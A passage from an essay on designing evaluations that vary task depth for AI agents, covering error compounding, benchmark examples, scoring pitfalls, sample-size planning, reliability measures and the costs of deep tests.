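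The model also raised more false alarms, wrongly flagging 1 of 3,860 new codes in the first half and 39 of 3,740 in the second. Distance can't explain this, because a new code has no earlier copy. By the second half, the model had more old codes to confuse a new one with, and the text was longer. The experiment can't separate these two causes.

The same study shows that the content of added text can matter more than its length. The irrelevant text that made the model lose count in every run lengthened the prompt by only 14% at step 100. A shorter insertion, a list of the codes the model had already seen, also made it lose count in every run, and sooner. A tester therefore needs more than one kind of filler to rule out context length as the cause.

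Scoring can also distort the results. Serval's first scoring program gave each line one label and checked the count before the rest of the calculation, so if the count was wrong, any later error on that line was not recorded. Serval replaced the program after an outside review and scored each part separately. Hou and colleagues left out replies that their software could not read, which were up to 9% of the total and mostly came from long problems. Counting them as wrong moved the halfway lengths by at most 5%, but in a test with more unreadable replies, leaving them out could hide much of the decline.

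Memorized solutions raise scores on small problems. Dziri and colleagues found that when GPT-3 solved a new multiplication, the smaller calculations inside it had usually appeared more often in the training data than those in the problems it got wrong. They also checked the written working for products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size not in the training data, and found that 82.3% of the correct final answers followed working with at least one error. A tester who marked only the answers would have concluded that the model could carry out the whole calculation, and would have mistaken the drop in scores on larger numbers for the point where it could no longer do so.

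## How to build an evaluation that varies depth

The rival explanations for long-task failures predict different results as a task gets deeper, so an evaluation can test them against each other by varying depth over a wide range and keeping everything else the same. People who disagree about the cause could still agree on this test before anyone runs it.

### Choosing what to vary

The right quantity depends on the failure that the tester suspects:

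| Quantity to vary | What to hold fixed | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| steps in one run | the kind of step | errors that multiply or lead to more errors |
| layers of software | the work done in each layer | overhead or retries that multiply |
| size of the input | the program and the kind of input | a changed growth rate |
| parts joined together | the parts themselves | parts that work alone but fail together |
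| successive edits | the kind of edit | damage that stays in the work |

Changing several of these at once makes the result hard to interpret. In *Agentick* (2026), a benchmark of games and puzzles, a higher difficulty level can mean a larger grid, more obstacles, more randomness and a longer task. Average success fell from 55% at the easiest level to 17% at the hardest, but nobody can tell which change was responsible. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) has separate settings for task length and difficulty.

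More steps do not always make a task deeper. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) distinguish a task's *work*, the number of operations it needs, from its *depth*, the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read one result before choosing the next command. To estimate depth, they told agents they had at most 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 turns and recorded the smallest limit at which either of two models succeeded.

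They applied this to 734 command-line tasks from six existing collections. Of the machine-generated tasks that their main model could solve, 94% needed no more than three turns. In two collections, nearly nine in ten needed only one turn, so an agent could write every command for those tasks in advance without reading any output. One of these two collections had a reported average of 16.3 turns, but that figure depends more on how models tend to work than on how many turns the tasks need.

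### Keeping each step equally hard

*Debugging code world models* (2026) shows one way to hold the difficulty of steps constant. It tested a model called CWM on predicting what nested functions return. The researchers first tried 25 functions that alter text, ten times each, and kept the 15 on which the model was right at least nine times. Average accuracy on these was 95.3%, so independent errors would give 91% at depth 2 and 79% at depth 5. The model scored 75% and 25%. With functions on other types of data, it was right every time at depth 5, so nesting alone does not explain the failures.

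A tester who copies this method should retest the chosen functions with fresh attempts. A function the model gets right 80% of the time has a 38% chance of scoring at least nine out of ten, so some of the selected functions will be harder than they looked.

Nobody can make real bug fixes equally hard, but a tester can measure how much the difficulty varies. Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, collected 100 chains of three to five related bugs from Python projects. In one condition, the agent worked on code that contained its own earlier fixes. In the control condition, the researchers put in the developers' fixes for all earlier bugs before each new one. GPT-5.5 fixed these shares of the bugs in three-bug chains:

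| Position of the bug | Code with the developers' earlier fixes | Code with the agent's earlier fixes |
|---|---|---|
| first | 61.2% | 62.5% |
| second | 70.4% | 40.5% |
| third | 75.9% | 28.2% |

The later bugs were easier, if anything, so the decline in the last column must come from the state of the code. The comparison may overstate the agent's mistakes a little, because some tests of later bugs depend on details that no agent could have inferred from the earlier bug reports.

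### Generating tasks with known answers

Deep tasks are useful only if the tester can grade them. Testers can build gradable deep tasks by joining small problems that already have tested solutions, because the joined solutions supply the answer. Several coding benchmarks do this or something similar.

An early example, *HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), adds one level of composition. For each problem in two older benchmarks, a model wrote a harder one whose solution should call the solution to the original. OpenAI's o1-mini solved 96.2% of the original HumanEval problems but only 76.2% of the extended ones. If the two parts had been equally hard and errors independent, it would have solved about 92.5%. However, the added part is harder by design, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of composition alone. Only 64% of the first reference solutions for HumanEval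 Pro worked, and people had to correct the rest over two further rounds.

*DynaCode* (2025) builds nested problems by joining 405 existing ones according to 16 patterns of which function calls which, and runs the joined solutions to get the expected outputs. This gives about 189 million possible problems. GPT-4o scored 72% on the collection that supplied most of the original problems and 55% on the nested ones. No pattern has more than five functions, though, which is too few to distinguish a steady error rate from one that rises slowly.

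The closest successor from 2026 is *CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026), which joins up to three bugs in one repair task and up to ten parts in three other kinds of task. An automated check accepts a joined repair task only if every bug is still present in the combined program and the combined reference solution passes the final tests. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed all 200 single bugs, 86.5% of the pairs and 78.6% of the groups of three. Its error rate on single bugs could still be as high as 1.5%, but independent errors at that rate would give about 96% for groups of three, so they cannot explain the drop. The agent wasn't told how many bugs there were, and because the bugs shared files, one fix could interfere with another.

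One of the other tasks shows why yes-or-no answers are a poor choice. The model has to judge whether two chains of Java functions always give the same result. Kimi K3 was right on 95.3% of single pairs and 73.3% of chains of ten, although independent errors would predict only 62%. Guessing can raise the score on long chains because a guess is right half the time. On chains that were equivalent, accuracy at depth 10 was close to 50% for both of the stronger models. A tester should use tasks whose answers have so many possible values that guessing rarely succeeds.

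### A worked design

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent that writes single functions well can also write long programs in which each function depends on the previous one. The tester can proceed as follows:

1. Write a pool of several hundred short specifications. Each describes a function that turns a list of 20 whole numbers from 0 to 10,006 into another such list, so any function can follow any other. One might swap neighbouring numbers. Another might add to each number the one before it, starting again from 0 after 10,006.
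2. Use only functions that never give the same output for two different inputs. A function that sorted the list would break this rule, and could hide an earlier mistake in the order of the numbers.
3. Give the agent one specification at a time. After writing each function, the agent runs the program so far on a sample list, and the first number in the result determines which specification it receives next. It therefore cannot write the whole program in advance.
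4. Run the reference solutions along the same path to find the right answers. The agent passes if its finished program gives the right output for 100 lists it has not seen.
5. Build programs of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 functions.

Doubling the depth at each step covers a wide range with relatively few functions, because one run at each of depths 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 takes 63 functions in total, one fewer than a single run at depth 64. Before the main test, the tester should set limits on turns, as Huang and colleagues did. If an agent can pass at depth 16 in three turns, it has found a way around the dependence, and the tester needs to fix the design.

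Choosing functions at random also removes a problem with METR's data, where a mixture of easy and hard tasks flattens the curve. Suppose that the agent always gets half the functions right and gets the other half right 98% of the time, which averages 99%. For two functions chosen at random, the average success rate is

(1 × 1 + 1 × 0.98 + 0.98 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.98) / 4 = 0.9801 = 0.99²

The same holds at every depth, so if errors are independent, the results follow pⁿ even though some functions are harder than others.

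### What the curve would show

The table gives expected pass rates for an agent that writes 99% of single functions correctly. The last two columns use the Weibull curve, with shape parameter k = 1.3 for a hazard that rises moderately during the task and k = 0.7 for one that falls.

| Functions | Independent errors | Rising hazard | Falling hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
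| 4 | 96% | 94% | 97% |
| 8 | 92% | 86% | 96% |
| 16 | 85% | 69% | 93% |
| 32 | 72% | 40% | 89% |
| 64 | 53% | 11% | 83% |

Up to four functions, the three agents are almost impossible to tell apart. At 64, one is usually right and another almost always fails.

Results that match the second column suggest that errors are independent. Lower results mean that later functions are riskier. The tester can find out why, as in the monthly accounts example, by starting some runs at function 33 with correct code and an empty context. If the agent does no better from there, the design did not hold difficulty fixed. Higher results suggest that the agent finds and repairs its own mistakes, or that it improves with practice during a run.

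Accuracy can also drop once and then level off. In *Playing Psychic* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 correctly predicted the output of single Python functions 94% of the time. Its accuracy was 79% for both two and three joined functions, whereas extrapolating from the results for one and two would have given about 67% for three. Joining functions at all seems to have caused the loss here, so a tester should compare deep results with those at depths 2 and 4 as well as depth 1.

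### How many runs it takes

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating in advance whether an evaluation is large enough to test a given hypothesis. Suppose the tester already knows that the agent's accuracy on single functions is exactly 99%, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a departure from independence and a 5% chance of a false alarm. A test at only one depth would need roughly the following number of programs:

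| Functions per program | Programs needed to detect a rising hazard | Programs needed to detect a falling hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 172 | 388 |
| 16 | 46 | 126 |
| 32 | 16 | 46 |
| 64 | 9 | 18 |

Detecting the rising hazard therefore takes less total work with deep tests. It requires 1,376 functions at depth 8 but only 576 at depth 64.

The tester also has to estimate the accuracy on single functions, and a small error in that estimate greatly changes the predicted pass rate at high depth. If an agent gets 990 of 1,000 single functions right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 98.2% to 99.5%. With independent errors, the pass rate at depth 64 would then be between 31% and 71%. It is better to fit one curve to all seven depths and estimate the accuracy and k together. With this method, detecting the rising hazard takes about 90 programs at each depth, and detecting the falling one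 takes about 120.

Running the same problem again is a poor substitute for running a new one. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 coding problems, with five runs for each prompt. About 80% of the time, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five. For the typical model, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the margin of error by only 14%. A tester still needs some repeats to separate variation between runs from variation between problems. Zhou and colleagues recommend starting with two or three runs per problem and spending the rest of the budget on more problems.

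For the worked design, a reasonable plan is to run 120 different programs at each depth and repeat 40 of them two more times each. That makes 200 runs at each depth and 1,400 in all, and the agent writes about 25,400 functions across them.

### Scoring more than the pass rate

Two agents can finish with equally good programs after making very different numbers of mistakes. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), agents worked through 280 chains of 20 successive requests, each based on real changes to Python projects. Every request began a new conversation but used the code left by the previous one, and hidden tests marked the code after each request. Each agent attempted every chain eight times:

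| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| code correct at the end | 66.7% | 53.2% | 51.1% |
| correct at every request, with nothing broken on the way | 55.8% | 38.7% | 40.9% |
| chains with at least one correct result in eight attempts | 83.9% | 63.9% | 77.5% |
| attempts in which the agent broke working code | 22.9% | 35.1% | 30.1% |
| typical number of calls to the model | 216 | 182 | 739 |

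GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3-Flash are about equal when judged by the state of the final code. But GLM-5.3-Flash made four times as many calls, and it succeeded at least once on more of the chains. A buyer who can check the result and try again might prefer GLM-5.3-Flash if its calls are cheap enough.

The choice of score also determines which departures from pⁿ a tester can see. Cuadron and Gupta found that a failure rate of 3% to 6% per request, multiplied over 20 requests, reproduces the strict rate in the second row. That score depends only on when the first failure occurs, so it contains no information about what happens afterwards. Their other measurements do. GPT-6 Astra completed 94% of requests when no earlier request was still failing, but only 69% when three or more were. Some of this is because harder requests tend to come together. To allow for that, the researchers gave agents the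 same requests on the developers' code, where the failure rate was still 9 to 19 percentage points lower. (The 20 requests in a chain do not all depend on one another, so its depth may be well below 20.)

The evaluation should score recovery separately. In the worked design, the tester can plant an error in one early function and record how often the finished program is still correct, ideally both with and without a warning. When GPT-6 Astra wasn't told that a request had failed, it repaired 12% of the newly failing tests during the next request. After a single message that verification had failed, it repaired 39%. Across the ten agents in the study, one such message and one repair attempt after every failed request raised the average share of chains with correct final code from 51% to 59%, but also led agents to break working code more often.

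### Measuring reliability as well as accuracy

A pass rate of 80% can mean that an agent always succeeds on four-fifths of tasks or that it succeeds four times out of five on every task. The first agent is much easier to use, because its owner can learn which tasks to avoid. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures of such differences, based on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures are dangerous. The measures fall under four dimensions:

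- *Consistency* is whether the agent gets the same result, takes similar actions and uses similar resources when it repeats a task.
- *Robustness* is whether it still succeeds when instructions have different wording, tools fail or data arrive in another format.
- *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher for its successes than for its failures.
- *Safety* is how often it breaks rules and how much harm results.

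To measure the consistency of results, the researchers ran every task five times. If p is the share of runs that succeeded, the task's score is

(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Five successes or five failures both score 1, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. An agent that always fails is therefore perfectly consistent, so the measure means little without the pass rate beside it. With only five runs, the scale also doesn't reach zero in practice, because an agent that succeeds at random half the time will score 0.2 on average.

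Two further measures compare the actions taken in different runs, one by how often each type of action occurs and the other by the order of the actions. Agents usually chose similar actions but varied the order. A fourth measure falls as cost, time or the number of calls varies more.

Rabanser and colleagues evaluated 15 models released over about two years, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on general-assistant tasks and simulated airline customer service. Accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and close to zero on the assistant tasks. Confidence ratings became more accurate and rule-breaking became rarer, but consistency remained low, and small models were often as consistent as large ones.

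The finding has limits. The customer-service set contained only 26 tasks because the researchers left out those with known errors. The overall score averages quite different measures, though it excludes safety so that good averages cannot hide rare disasters. Comparing how fast this score and accuracy improve also depends on how each scale works. Nor did the study vary the depth of a fixed task, which the repeated runs in the worked design make possible. At depth 64, an agent that makes independent errors at the same rate in every program would pass about half its runs and score close to the minimum for consistency. An agent that always fails the same half of the programs would have the same pass rate but a perfect consistency score, and its developer should look for particular functions that it gets wrong.

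### Keeping developers from training to the test

Once a benchmark becomes popular, developers train on tasks like it. Fang and colleagues show how much this can help. They trained the small model Qwen3.5-9B on its own successful attempts at single bugs and pairs of bugs:

| | One bug | Two bugs | Three bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 44.6% | 18.3% | 7.4% |
| after training | 65.0% | 46.3% | 11.5% |
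| independent errors, after training | 65.0% | 42.3% | 27.5% |

After training, the model did slightly better on pairs of bugs than its accuracy on single bugs would predict, but much worse on groups of three. A tester who saw only the results for single bugs and pairs would have expected more than twice the actual result for groups of three. Training on groups of three as well raised that result only to 12.5%, so they must be hard for some reason other than unfamiliar depth.

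Better scores after such training can reflect real improvement. *R-Horizon* (2025) trained models on chains of connected problems, and their scores on a standard mathematics competition also rose, by 7.5 points. The tester needs to know whether the improvement extends to greater depths and unfamiliar parts. In the worked design, the tester could publish the software that joins the functions, along with example programs of up to 16 functions, but keep the programs at depths 32 and 64 and a separate pool of functions private. The software can make new programs at any time, so nobody has to reuse one that a developer has seen.

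### Cost, realism and cheaper substitutes

Deep tasks are now cheap to produce. Fang and colleagues made more than 1,700 without calling a language model, and Huang and colleagues used an agent to write theirs and paid about $1.08 per accepted task. Running the tasks costs more. If each function in the worked design costs two cents, the full plan of 25,400 functions costs about $500, half of it for depth 64. The real bug fixes in Jin and colleagues' chains cost about $2 each with GPT-5.5, so the same number of fixes would cost about $50,000. The cost can also grow faster than depth, because an agent often rereads its earlier work.

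The most serious objection is that artificial chains may not resemble real work. The worked design has exact specifications and no surprises, whereas the deep human-written tasks that Huang and colleagues examined were deep because of slow commands, long outputs, old software versions and damaged files. Their results still suggest that depth matters outside artificial chains. On 105 human-written or human-reviewed tasks, models did worse on the deeper ones even after controlling for the amount of work (a correlation of −0.31). Huang and colleagues also built 105 deep tasks from real software, in which each part needs something the previous part produced, and none of six current models completed half of them. A tester can use artificial chains to find out how errors grow, then check for the same pattern in a smaller set of realistic tasks.

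Relying on real histories can limit both the length and the number of chains. Jin and colleagues could not find chains of more than five bugs in their sources. *SWE-Chain* (2026), which asks agents to upgrade software packages through successive releases, contains only 12 chains, too few to measure small differences between agents.

Several cheaper tests are defensible in particular circumstances:

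- A buyer who only needs to know whether an agent succeeds at least 90% of the time can run it at the full depth and nowhere else. If it succeeds 29 times in a row, a success rate below 90% is unlikely (0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7%). If three of the first five runs fail, the buyer can stop.
- A developer comparing versions of the same agent can use a simple simulated environment, as long as a few long runs on real work put the versions in the same order.
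- A tester who can save an agent's files and context can run the first half of a task a few times and continue from the saved states many times. If 70% of runs are correct at depth 32, and 60% of continuations from those runs are correct at depth 64, the overall rate is 42%. The saved states must be a fair sample of the correct ones.
- Multiplying success rates from short tests is reasonable once a full test on similar tasks has found independent errors, and only up to the depth which that test covered.

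A company can also reduce the depth it needs to test. If someone checks the agent's code after every eight functions and has every mistake fixed before the work continues, the agent never builds more than eight functions on unchecked work. Cuadron and Gupta found that after an agent had repaired a failed request, the next request failed no more often than it did on code that had passed all its tests. The company then needs to test the agent at depth 8 and separately test whether the checks find the mistakes. Another AI model may not be good enough to do the checking, because the ten models in that study judged finished code correctly only 53% of the time.
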